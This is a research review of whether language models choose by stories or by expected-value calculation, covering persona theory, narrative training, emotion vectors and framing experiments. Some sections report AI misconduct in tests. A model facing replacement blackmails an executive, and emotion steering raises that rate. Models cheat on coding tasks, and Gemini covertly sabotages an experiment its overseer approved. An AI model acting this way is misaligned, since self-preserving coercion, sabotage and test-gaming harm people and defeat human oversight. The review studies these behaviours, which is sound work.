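The largest open question is whether understanding the Assistant character would be enough to predict everything the system does. On one view, the network is a neutral simulator, like an operating system, and any goals belong to the character. On the opposite view, the network has alien goals of its own, which the Assistant hides. On one of the views in between, a simple mechanism might keep switching to whichever character holds the user's attention, even if none of the characters aims to hold it.

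The network might also be simulating a whole story in which the Assistant is a character. In *Breaking Bad*, a decent man gradually becomes a criminal. In a similar story, the Assistant could start behaving badly without having planned to, because that is what happens in the plot. Marks and colleagues raise this possibility, which they call "narrative agency."

One experiment is at least consistent with the idea that a model trained on text might act on stories. Researchers wrote a user's message that promised the model a dice problem if a coin landed heads and a script for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails, and stopped the text just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the message, it consistently favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically gave each side about half.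 The model may have learned to continue texts so that things turn out as the Assistant would like. The network might equally have preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits might be carrying over into text written in other voices. On any of these readings, the 88% is not an estimate of how coins land, so the probability a model gives to a piece of text can be a poor guide to the odds it would state.

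### Playing a character is not choosing by an explanation

Even if the persona selection model is right, models may not choose the way Conviction Narrative Theory says people do. The persona selection model describes whose behaviour the network imitates, while Conviction Narrative Theory describes what happens to the other explanations once one seems to fit. A model playing a careful actuary would multiply values by probabilities, because actuaries do. A system with no character at all could still settle on one explanation of a credential mismatch and ignore the rest.

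Changing an AI's name in the prompt changes the character but not the consequences of its actions, so the effects of the two can be tested separately. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, in which Claude Sonnet 4 has an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it called the AI Claude, although the rate was still quite high under the name Claude.

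Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on how AIs behave in the stories it has read. The name test fits this explanation, but safety training may simply have tied good behaviour to the name Claude, and so have less effect under other names. The character the model plays would then affect its behaviour even if the model did not treat the prompt as a story.

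### Training on better stories

If models learn how to behave from fiction about machines, stories about well-behaved AIs should improve their behavior. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens (word fragments) of stories in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The stories were not designed around blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. After some ordinary chat training, the model misbehaved significantly less than one that had not been trained on the stories.

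In a larger experiment, training on a mixture of positive stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories account for only part of such improvements. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the documents alone.

It is not clear that the improvement depends on their being stories. They also narrate a character's reasons, and reasons worked well in other forms:

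- Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI simply passing up temptations like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%.
- Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%.
- Chats in which the AI advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma did as well as that larger set with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

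The AI has no dramatic role in the advice chats. Kutasov and colleagues say they are uncertain what the stories need to contain, and suggest that any stories showing AI as kind and ethical might be enough.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives cleaner evidence that stories can shape an assistant. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people helping each other, none of which included an AI. In 100 of the stories, the helper responded to an insult with subtly harmful advice. The trained model then gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations where the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite.

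In another experiment, the stories hinted through body language that a helper liked or disliked working on spreadsheets. The helper never said so, and gave good advice either way. Afterwards, the model Kimi-K2.6 had to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. It chose the spreadsheet task 66% of the time if the helpers had seemed to like spreadsheets, and 16% if they had seemed to dislike them. The narration gave the model no information about the outcome of either task. It seems to have changed the model's preferences, which an agent that calculates could represent as different utilities.

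Models picked up quirks more often from characters who resembled the Assistant. When helpful and dismissive characters had different quirks, the trained assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10%. According to the paper, these results may conflict with the persona selection model. Under that model, an assistant that writes a story on request reveals nothing about its own character, so there is little reason to expect training on the story to change the Assistant.

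### Parts of the network that respond to stories

In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (October 2026), Liu, Joshi and colleagues looked more directly for the mechanisms behind this. They used short passages rated from 1 to 5 for how story-like they were. Each rating was the average of scores for agents, sequence of events and an imaginable world. They searched GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for components whose activity rose with the rating. They then ablated (switched off) these components and compared the damage with that from switching off the same number at random.

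The clearest results came from features, which are patterns of activity that a second network identifies in the first. When the researchers switched off, or ablated, the story-related features, all three models got worse at predicting text. The correlation between how story-like a text was and how much prediction worsened was between 0.83 and 0.86, compared with near zero after random ablation. Gemma and Llama also wrote less story-like stories. Llama's score for agents fell by 1.53 points, compared with 0.06 after random ablation. When the researchers switched off only the features most closely tied to agents and asked Llama for a story about repairing a bicycle, it began, "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience".

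It is less clear what else these features do. Liu and colleagues tested Gemma and Llama on six standard tests, leaving out GPT-2 because its scores were close to guessing. The table shows the change in accuracy from ablating the story-related features minus the change from random ablation, in percentage points. A negative number means that the story-related features mattered more than others.

| Test | Gemma | Llama |
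|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right ending for a story, in English | −9.1 | −6.4 |
| Answering questions about events in personal blogs | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Elementary science questions | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| Preferring true answers to common misconceptions | +2.8 | +2.5 |
| Preferring replies faithful to supplied facts | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| Preferring replies that the evidence supports | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The first three rows are consistent with the features helping with stories in particular. The last three tested whether models use narrative to fill gaps in their knowledge. If they do, removing the features should have made false answers less attractive, but that happened on only one of the three tests. Story completion in Russian, Chinese and Hindi got worse in Gemma but hardly changed in Llama.

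Liu and colleagues admit that their test is circular, because it uses tasks about narratives to find out whether narrative helps with making sense of things. Many of the features also seem to respond to punctuation, and none of the tests involved choosing an action under uncertainty. The study shows that these fairly small models have components that help them handle stories, but it does not show that any model uses those components to make decisions.

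### Emotions that change choices

Research on emotion bears more directly on decisions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for something like affective evaluation, the emotional reaction to imagined futures that guides people in Conviction Narrative Theory. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and recorded its average internal activity for each emotion. They then subtracted what the emotions had in common, which left a distinctive pattern for each, called an emotion vector. They could measure how active a vector was, or add it to the network's activity and see what changed, which is known as steering.

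They first asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and, separately, asked how it would feel about each one. The more strongly an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the more the model tended to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.71. Adding that vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's preference score by 212 points on average. On the usual scale for such scores, an increase of that size would lead the model to choose an activity about 77% of the time instead of half the time. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered the score by 303 points.

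The researchers found larger effects in a test where the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it to zero. On programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70% when they amplified it, sometimes with no sign of emotion in its writing.

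Every blackmail condition used the same prompt, so the model's choices changed without any change in the facts. This is the closest anyone has come to finding affective evaluation in a language model. But steering may have changed the model's beliefs as well as its reaction to them. In one desperate transcript, the model describes threatening the executive as its "only chance to survive". If the vector made every other option look hopeless, the model could have chosen blackmail because it misjudged the odds.

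The vectors could even be part of how a network keeps track of stakes. The "terrified" vector was more active when a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol than when the reported dose was 1,000 mg. That is expected if the vector reflects danger, but a utility would also change with the dose. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting mood. The vectors followed whatever emotion was relevant to the current passage, whereas in people, according to Johnson and colleagues, emotion helps keep a plan going through doubts. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering also works in nine much smaller models, but it measured shifts in emotional activity, not choices.

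### Does it matter whether the model suspects a test?

A sceptic could say that models in these experiments are just acting out a plot. The blackmail scenario has an affair, a deadline and a threatened machine, so a good predictor of text would predict blackmail. If models misbehave because they recognise a staged drama and play the villain, they should misbehave more when they suspect the situation isn't real.

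*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the research that introduced the blackmail scenario, includes a small comparison of how a model behaved when it did and did not voice suspicion of a test. Models were placed in a fictional AI project whose leader had approved an experiment over the model's objections. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it wrote that the scenario might be a test, and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. If suspicion made no difference, the expected numbers would be about 6.6 and 4.4, very close to the actual result. Lynch and colleagues call this weak evidence either way. They also note that Gemini was the only model that regularly sabotaged covertly and the one that most often suspected a test.

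Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour is evidence against the idea that models act out the villain's role. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an early version in their blackmail experiments because the final one recognised the test too readily to blackmail anyone. A model inclined to play the villain would have blackmailed someone anyway. The final version could still have been playing a different role, that of a well-behaved AI being tested.

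The evidence is thin, but it gives little support to the idea that models misbehave because they know they are in a drama. It does not rule out that a model could continue a familiar plot without representing it as fiction, just as people can follow a story about their own lives without thinking of it as one. In that case, we could not tell whether a model was following a plot by checking whether it mentions a test.

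In one of the sabotage runs, Gemini's written reasoning reads like a story about what would happen next. It predicted that if it cancelled the job, the team would notice and probably restart it, so it decided to interfere quietly. It described one outcome of cancelling and didn't assign a probability to any other. As with any chain of thought, this may not be how it reached the decision.

### Training that rewards calculation

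The best reason to doubt that models act on stories is that developers no longer train them only on text. Developers also have models attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and reinforce whatever led to correct answers. A plausible continuation that gets the wrong answer receives no reward. If calculating gives better answers than continuing a familiar pattern, this training should favour calculating.

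Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters. Networks that started from random settings have learned to play chess and Go better than any human without seeing human games. How much language models learn in this way is disputed. In one study they struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that post-training mostly draws out existing abilities. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect larger-scale post-training to allow more behaviour that doesn't come from a character. They add that the persona selection model's predictions did not seem to become less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

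Recent models do come closer to choosing by expected value when they are given the probabilities and payoffs. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of 20 tokens (points in a game) or nothing. GPT-4.1 was indifferent when the sure amount was 7.57, well below the gamble's expected value of 10. GPT-5.6 was indifferent at 9.49, which the researchers treat as exact neutrality towards risk. Earlier models were also closer to neutral when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that newer models are increasingly working out the expected value.

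The trend has exceptions. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than other leading models, and several models became more cautious as the sums grew. Claude Sonnet 5 would accept a certain payment about 24% below a gamble's average value when that average was $10 million, compared with 10% below when it was $10. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may be copying people, who also get more cautious as stakes rise, or that safety training may have made them careful. The caution could also be sensible expected-utility reasoning, since the ten-millionth dollar is usually worth less to someone than the tenth.

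The newer models differ from the older ones in many ways, so none of this shows that checkable tasks caused the change. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. They tested 20 models on risky choices and found that those built for step-by-step reasoning came closer to maximising expected payoff than conversational ones. Comparisons between paired open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key factor.

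Training on checkable tasks rewards whatever passes the check, which need not involve weighing odds. Suppose deleting a volume fixes the problem in 499 practice tasks out of 500 and destroys live data in the other. If the check tests only whether the program runs, training will favour deletion every time. Even with a perfect check, the model might only learn a habit that works well on average, without estimating any probabilities.

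The gambles are also far easier than the decision the PocketOS agent faced. Mikaelson and colleagues gave the models both outcomes and told them the odds were even, so the models only had to multiply. The agent would have had to realize that it could lose live data and then estimate how likely that was. It could have taken both the possibility and the probability from a story.

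## Choices when the story changes and the odds do not

In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London changed the story around a choice but kept every probability and payoff the same, to see how much the story affects a model's choices. He was testing whether language models follow prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to explain why people depart from expected utility. According to that theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain.

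### Three options worth half a point each

All of Payne's scenarios had the same three underlying options: half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points. Each option is worth 0.5 points on average.

Each scenario has a gain version and a loss version. In one scenario, the model is head coach in a championship game with two minutes left. In the gain version, the game is tied and the options help the team build a lead. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind and the options stop the opponent from pulling further ahead.

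Payne tested five model configurations: GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Each made 25 decisions on each of the two versions of seven scenarios, one of which was a French translation of another, for a total of 1,750 decisions. He also gave versions written in mathematical symbols to GPT-4o and o3 only, which brought the total to 2,550. The table pools the five configurations.

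| Scenario | Sure option, loss version | Sure option, gain version | Riskiest option, loss version | Riskiest option, gain version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 8.0% | 88.8% | 85.6% | 0.8% |
| Career change | 87.2% | 41.6% | 0% | 4.8% |
| Company merger | 65.6% | 62.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Naval crisis | 24.2% | 54.6% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Border dispute | 25.2% | 67.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Border dispute, in French | 24.8% | 40.0% | 6.4% | 3.3% |
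| Trade route | 88.0% | 82.1% | 0% | 0% |

In the coach scenario, all five configurations made the choices prospect theory predicts. The same pattern appeared more weakly in the naval crisis and the border dispute. It reversed in the career scenario, where the models mostly took a guaranteed job when their industry was in decline and took more risk when new fields were opening up. In the merger scenario, the choices were almost the same in both versions. Payne concluded that the kind of situation matters more than whether the outcomes are gains or losses. He thinks, for instance, that the language of diplomacy evokes a "responsible actor" who avoids escalation.

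Payne then removed the story and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same three gambles in formal notation, with a starting point either at or below a reference level. o3 rated the options equally good in all 200 runs, and GPT-4o did so in 196 of 200. When Payne repeated the test and required a choice, both models took the sure option in all 399 valid runs, regardless of the starting point. In one of those runs, o3 described this as "a natural tie-breaker". Payne concluded that for these models context is "not just influential; it is determinative".

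### What a tie can show

The symbolic problems also differed from the stories in their instructions. The prompt stated that the value of a change equals its size, asked for the option with the highest expected value, and allowed the model to declare a tie. Under those instructions, indifference is the correct answer. The coach in the story was not told to maximise expected points or that he could decline to choose.

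The forced-choice runs are a fairer comparison because there too the model had to pick something. They support Payne up to a point. Without a story, GPT-4o and o3 broke ties by playing safe, and the story of the losing team reversed that. But breaking a tie takes much less influence than overriding a probability, because when three options are exactly equal, the slightest further consideration can decide between them. Someone who maximises expected value can use any tie-breaker without being inconsistent. So the swing of about 80 percentage points in the championship game doesn't measure how strongly the story influenced the choice. Measuring that would require options of unequal value.

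Payne had two language models check the written rationales for expected-value calculations. They found calculations in 70 to 80% of decisions about the merger and the career, about half of those about the game, and 20 to 35% of those about geopolitics. o3 calculated correctly in about 85% of its military decisions and still took more risk in the loss versions. The options had equal expected value, so the story was not overriding the mathematics, contrary to Payne's description. In one decision about the naval crisis, o3 worked out that all three options were worth 0.5, wrote that the remaining question was "downside risk vs. strategic signalling", and sent ships. In another, it did the same sums and chose to negotiate.

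The scenarios also change what a point is worth. Suppose the coach cares only about winning and the game ends after this one decision. In the tied game any lead is enough, so the sure half point always wins, the middle option wins half the time and the riskiest wins a quarter of the time. The sure option therefore maximizes expected utility, and the models chose it. If the team were a point and a half behind, and the options added to its own score, the two-point gamble would maximize expected utility because only it could win. The career scenario may be similar, since a person whose livelihood is under threat has good reason to take a guaranteed job. An agent that maximizes expected utility, with ordinary human utilities, could therefore produce both the classic effect and its reversal.

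This defence fits the losing coach less well than it first appears to. His team was 15 points behind, and the best any option could do was stop the opponent from adding two more. GPT-4o dismissed the safe option as unlikely to change the result, which was just as true of the riskiest one, and then chose the riskiest, saying it might "potentially spark a rally". The prompt did not list a rally among the outcomes. The model may have filled in a thin description with what it knows about sport, where bold play sometimes turns a game, or it may have followed the plot of a comeback. This is the closest the experiment comes to showing a choice based on narrative, but the evidence is a written rationale. Payne asked for the decision and the rationale in a single reply so that the reasons would be part of the decision, but that doesn't guarantee that they were.

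### Changing only the words

*Framing Matters* (2026) argues that research on language models often confuses framing with persuasion or with a change in the facts. This criticism applies to most of Payne's comparisons, because a losing team and a level team are in different situations. The exception is the border dispute presented in French, which has the same story and numbers as the English version. The models chose the riskiest option in 12 of 245 decisions in French and in none of 240 in English, a small effect that comes from the language alone.

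A difference in choices between two logically equivalent descriptions is harder to reconcile with calculation, but it may have nothing to do with narrative. In the classic example, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. People tend to prefer the certain programme. If they read instead that 400 people will die for certain under that programme, they tend to prefer the gamble.

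In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) used this problem and three others, about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, and worded each in terms of both gains and losses. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. GPT-4.1 chose the certain option 100% of the time under gain wording and 38% under loss wording. The gap between the two wordings was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 27 percentage points, and largest for Llama 4 Maverick, at 79.

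These problems are also ties or near-ties, since a third of 600 is 200. They may also be less equivalent than they look. David Mandel, a psychologist whom Payne cites, found that the effect in people largely disappears after accounting for how they read the numbers. "200 people are saved" can mean that at least 200 are saved, and "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 die. People who read them that way are comparing different outcomes, so they have a good reason to choose differently.

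In other runs, the models could first read up to four of seven cards with facts about the two options. GPT-4.1's gap then fell from 62 points to 4. This may be because wording matters most when a model has little other information. But most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, such as side effects and delays, which would push a model towards the certain option under either wording. GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from 60 points to 36 with two cards but rose to 66 with four, which neither explanation predicts.

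Advice is closer to what people use these models for than lotteries are. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues wrote 240 scenarios in which someone is considering a treatment, an investment, a course or a legal claim. The prompt gave either the chance of success or the chance of failure, so a 60% chance of success in one version became a 40% chance of failure in the other. Seven models had to recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain".

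The models' recommendations differed between the prompt that mentioned success and the one that mentioned failure in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. They flipped between "yes" and "no" in only 42 cases (0.63%). The most common change, in 1,301 cases, was from "uncertain" in the success version to "no" in the failure version. In a follow-up with three of the models, repeating an identical prompt changed the answer only 7.1% of the time, so ordinary randomness cannot explain the difference.

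Zhang and colleagues then tried two remedies. When the prompt stated both probabilities, the rate of change in the follow-up fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. When it stated one and told the model to work out the other and rely on the underlying odds, the rate fell only to 22.8%. All of these models can subtract 40 from 100, so they don't seem to be failing at arithmetic. They may be reacting to whichever number appears next to the bad outcome. The models' risk ratings fit this explanation. Loss wording raised them by 0.54 points on a five-point scale when success had a 20% chance and the prompt therefore mentioned an 80% chance of failure, but by only 0.11 points when success had an 80% chance and the prompt mentioned a 20% chance of failure.

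A more charitable explanation is that people who mention the chance of failure are often worried about it, and an adviser might reasonably treat the mention as a sign of worry. Stating the chances of both failure and success would remove that sign, so this explanation also fits the fact that the remedy works. Neither explanation involves a change of narrative, because the patient, the treatment and the possible futures are the same in both versions.

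Agents often read that a command "may" affect other systems, or that data loss is "unlikely", without being given a probability. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when such words replace numbers. They first had seven models choose between a prize with a stated probability and the same prize with a chance described only by a phrase such as "highly likely". If a model chose the two equally often, they took the stated probability as the phrase's meaning for that model. They then ran 35 pairs of lotteries, 256 times each, with numbers and again with the closest matching phrases.

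The choices changed even though the researchers had matched phrases to probabilities using each model's own reading of the phrases. When they fitted prospect theory to the choices, the estimates of how the models weighed losses and probabilities shifted considerably, and more than the estimates of their general taste for risk. Wang and colleagues could not interpret any pattern in the shifts. Some of the instability may come from the matching, since 14 phrases can't reproduce every probability exactly. A bigger limitation is that the researchers switched off reasoning in the open models and forbade the others to calculate expected values. They wanted quick, intuitive answers like those people give, so the experiment does not show what a model does when it is free to calculate.

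Choices alone can also hide the effect of wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) is a case study of a decision model called Jev, which returns a probability for each option along with its choice. When two options had equal expected value, loss wording raised the probability Jev gave the risky one by about 34 percentage points, but Jev still chose the certain option in 485 of 500 loss-worded runs. In an edited version of the same problem, loss wording lowered the risky option's probability by about 11 points. A general tendency to gamble when facing losses would not change direction after an edit, so much of the effect must have come from the particular sentences used.

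### Between wording and story

Language models' training data includes descriptions of these experiments, which could also produce a framing effect. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran classic psychology experiments on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Half the prompts named the experiment and half presented it as a routine task. Bose measured the framing effect as the share of sure-option choices under gain wording minus the share under loss wording. This difference is about 0.50 in people. For the model, it was close to zero when the prompt presented a routine task and between 0.62 and 0.79 when the prompt named the experiment. With the experiment named, the effect was larger for an invented logistics problem than for the textbook disease problem.

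The model behaved similarly in Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give an obviously wrong answer before the participant speaks. It never went along with the group in the routine version of the textbook task, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named Asch. In some replies it wrote down the correct length of the line and then gave the group's answer anyway. The model seems to have been playing a participant in a famous study. If so, a story influenced its choice, but that story was about the model's own role, not the lines or the disease. Bose points out that the name of the experiment may simply have hinted at the expected answer.

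This kind of role-playing is unlikely to explain the other results. The advice prompts did not mention an experiment, and gpt-oss-120B did not show the effect on the textbook disease problem without its label.

The largest effect of rewording comes from a voting problem in which everyone must choose A or B. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave it to 82 models, 20 times in each of two wordings. In the first wording, those who choose A will survive, and those who choose B will die if less than half of people choose B. In the second, if most people choose A, those who chose B will die, and if most choose B, everyone will survive. The models chose B in 4.3% of runs with the first wording and 68.8% with the second.

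| Model family | Chose B, first wording | Chose B, second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0% | 100% |
| Llama | 0% | 85% |
| Claude | 0% | 71% |
| GPT | 9% | 71% |
| Gemini | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 35% |

In these figures, refusals count as not choosing B. Whenever a Claude model gave a valid answer, it chose A under the first wording and B under the second.

Except in an exact tie, the two wordings give each voter the same result, so Wang and Zhang treat the shift as a pure framing effect. But the odds are not fixed, because the danger of choosing B depends on what everyone else chooses, which the prompt doesn't specify. A voter who reads that everyone survives if most people choose B may well expect more people to choose it. Choosing B is then safer, and also more useful to the others who have chosen it. If the models reasoned this way, they were acting on a probability that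 the wording had changed.

The models might not have reasoned, since the prompt demanded a one-letter answer. The wordings also encourage a reader to imagine different things. The first begins with one person and a safe choice, while the second describes two futures for a whole population. Of the results from equivalent prompts, this one looks most like the process in Conviction Narrative Theory, in which people picture a future and react to it. But it rests on one pair of prompts, and at the low randomness setting the researchers used, 20 runs of a model are not much more informative than one.

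A similar effect appears in shopping choices that involve no risk. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), 12 models chose between standard and premium versions of 100 products, from jam to chef's knives, after reading a sentence or two that presented the purchase as either a pleasure or a practical matter. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the purchase was presented as a pleasure.

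Some of the cues give a real reason to spend more. A shopper who wants a treat after earning a small reward benefits more from the fancy jam than one who is restocking a cupboard, and that cue had the largest effect. Paying with a gift card shouldn't matter if the shopper keeps the unspent balance, yet it raised premium choices by 36% over paying from a bank account. In another test, the prompt listed eight example purchases of other products before a question with no cue. The models chose the premium version 49% of the time when all eight were practical and 74% when all eight were for pleasure. The examples contained no information about the last product. They may have suggested the kind of shopper or occasion, a small piece of narrative that would have changed how much weight the model gave to quality relative to money.

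### When the numbers give an answer

The best evidence that models calculate comes from choices in which one option is better on average. Ge and colleagues used three such choices in their comparison of 20 models. One is between an 80% chance of winning $5,000 and a certain $3,500. The gamble is better because it is worth $4,000 on average. The researchers then turned the wins into losses. The certain loss of $3,500 is now better, because an 80% chance of losing $5,000 costs $4,000 on average. People tend to choose the worse option in both cases, taking the sure gain and gambling on the loss.

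This test changes the outcomes as well as their description, although Ge and colleagues call it a test of framing. That makes it more useful here, because someone who calculates expected value has to switch options, and someone who always plays safe will be wrong half the time. The choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had a correlation of between 0.86 and 1 with those of a perfect expected-value maximiser. For the conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, the correlation was below 0.5. For 360 people who made the same choices it was 0.14, partly because the researchers had picked gambles that people usually get wrong. The conversational models also changed their answers when the two options swapped places, which the reasoning models hardly did.

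In another condition, the models saw a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of the odds. All of them moved away from the maximiser's choices. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but large for the conversational models and most of the smaller open reasoning models. An agent in the PocketOS agent's position would probably not have even a list like that.

Payne found no systematic difference between models that reason at length and models that don't, which seems to contradict this. The most likely reason is that the three options in his scenarios had equal expected values. In the choices that Ge and colleagues set, a model can decide by calculating expected values, and training in mathematical reasoning helps it do so. In Payne's scenarios that calculation favors no option, so the model has to choose on some other basis.

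Reasoning also fails to remove the effect when the prompt doesn't quantify how good or bad the outcomes are. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5, a reasoning model, changed 33.4% of its recommendations between the two wordings, compared with 29.2% for the conversational GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-5 could not have calculated whether a 60% chance of success justified the treatment, because the prompt did not put a number on how bad failure would be. In the shopping study, letting four Qwen models reason before choosing did not make them less sensitive to the cues, and it made two of them more sensitive.

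*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* includes a gambling task in which a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and the player bets on the colour. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored close to a strategy that maximises expected utility, which could suggest calculation, but they staked about 90% of their points whether the boxes were split six to four or nine to one. People staked little when the odds were close and much more when they weren't.

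The unvarying bets can be correct even when the odds change. If a correct bet wins the sum staked and a wrong one loses it, as in the usual form of this task, betting on the larger group gains an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points for every point staked, even at six to four. A player who wants the highest expected score should therefore always bet as much as possible. But a player who had only learned to bet big on the more common colour would do the same, so we can't tell from these bets alone whether a player weighed the odds. Gemini 1.5 Pro also picked the more common colour nearly every time, but it usually staked less than 30% and scored below the human players.

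In a second task, the player draws cards from four decks with unknown odds and learns from experience which ones pay. All five models did better than people. By the end, the models mostly drew from the two good decks, which had the same long-run return. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini preferred the deck with rarer penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred the one with smaller, more frequent penalties. People drew from both about equally. So models can have stable and quite different preferences between equally good options even without a story, and a similar preference in one of Payne's scenarios need not have come from the story either.

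The shopping study did not involve odds, but it shows that choices can be orderly and still depend on context. Doubling the price of the premium version relative to the standard one cut its share of choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised that share by 44 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that the choices are consistent with utility maximisation. The cues changed a model's choices most when it had been nearly undecided without them. A person weighing price against quality would also be easiest to sway when close to indifferent.

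Almost anything can influence an agent's utilities without stopping it from maximising utility. If a story makes an agent care more about finishing a task and less about the data it might destroy, the agent can calculate expected utility correctly and still choose differently than it would under another story. The theory rules out such a difference only if the experimenter has fixed the agent's values as well as the odds.

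### The newest models

Mikaelson and colleagues come closest to repeating this kind of test on current models, by offering them bets with payoffs in different kinds of goods. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-v4-pro generally took the bet with the highest expected value, whatever its subject, but Claude Opus 5 was more cautious about some subjects than others.

The first three models seemed to work from the bare numbers in the bet, without allowing for the lower value of each extra unit. This maximises expected value but can give poor expected utility. Someone who needs one dose of a medicine to survive is much better off with a certain dose than with an even chance of three. Opus 5 responded to what the payoff was and to moral rules about what one may gamble with. Such sensitivity to context would be a bias in a bet on points, but it may be good judgment in a bet on medicine. A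 careful decision-maker would consider both the payoff and the moral rules, but an agent reacting to the story around the numbers would respond to them too, so these choices don't show which kind of agent Opus 5 is.

Newer models are not uniformly less sensitive to context. In the shopping study, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reacted more strongly to the cues, on average, than the largest Qwen model tested. Sun and colleagues suggest that the best models may be inferring what the user wants from very little information. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in 2026, gave different advice under success and failure wording in 22.8% of cases, although the user's wishes were the same under both.

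## Whether models act on the probabilities they state

Most of the framing experiments gave the models the odds or made them easy to work out. An agent at work usually has to estimate the odds itself. It will state a probability if asked, but that number may have no connection with what it does next. When a model's actions don't match the beliefs it states or encodes, researchers call this a belief-action gap or a knowing-doing gap.

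It is hard to show that a model's actions contradict the probabilities it states, because the choice also depends on the model's values. Suppose the PocketOS agent had put the chance of destroying live data at 5% and then deleted the volume. With the values invented earlier, +1 for a clean repair and −1,000 for losing live data, deletion would have had an expected utility of about −49, so it would have been inconsistent with the agent's estimate. But nobody knows what values the agent had, if any. An agent that cared very little about the data could have believed the 5% estimate, acted on it and still deleted the volume.

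### Testing beliefs without knowing the values

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain illness. They gave it the same details in a separate conversation, so that it could not adjust its decision to match the probability it had stated, and asked it to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. They used each patient's stated probability, the model's action and the true diagnosis, which the model never saw, to check whether any roughly rational agent, whatever its values, could have held those probabilities and taken those actions.

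Under their broad definition, a roughly rational agent tends towards actions with higher expected utility but may choose partly at random or stay close to a habit. It can have any values that depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Without that restriction, a theorist could explain any set of decisions by supposing that the agent liked treating those particular patients that way.

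The first condition is that once we know the stated probability, the action should tell us nothing more about whether the patient is ill. If *a* is the action, *θ* the true state (1 for ill, 0 for healthy) and *p* the stated probability, this is

*a* ⊥ *θ* | *p*

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the vertical bar means "given". The agent can't see the true state, so it can respond to it only through its belief. If *p* really is that belief, it already contains everything the agent has to go on.

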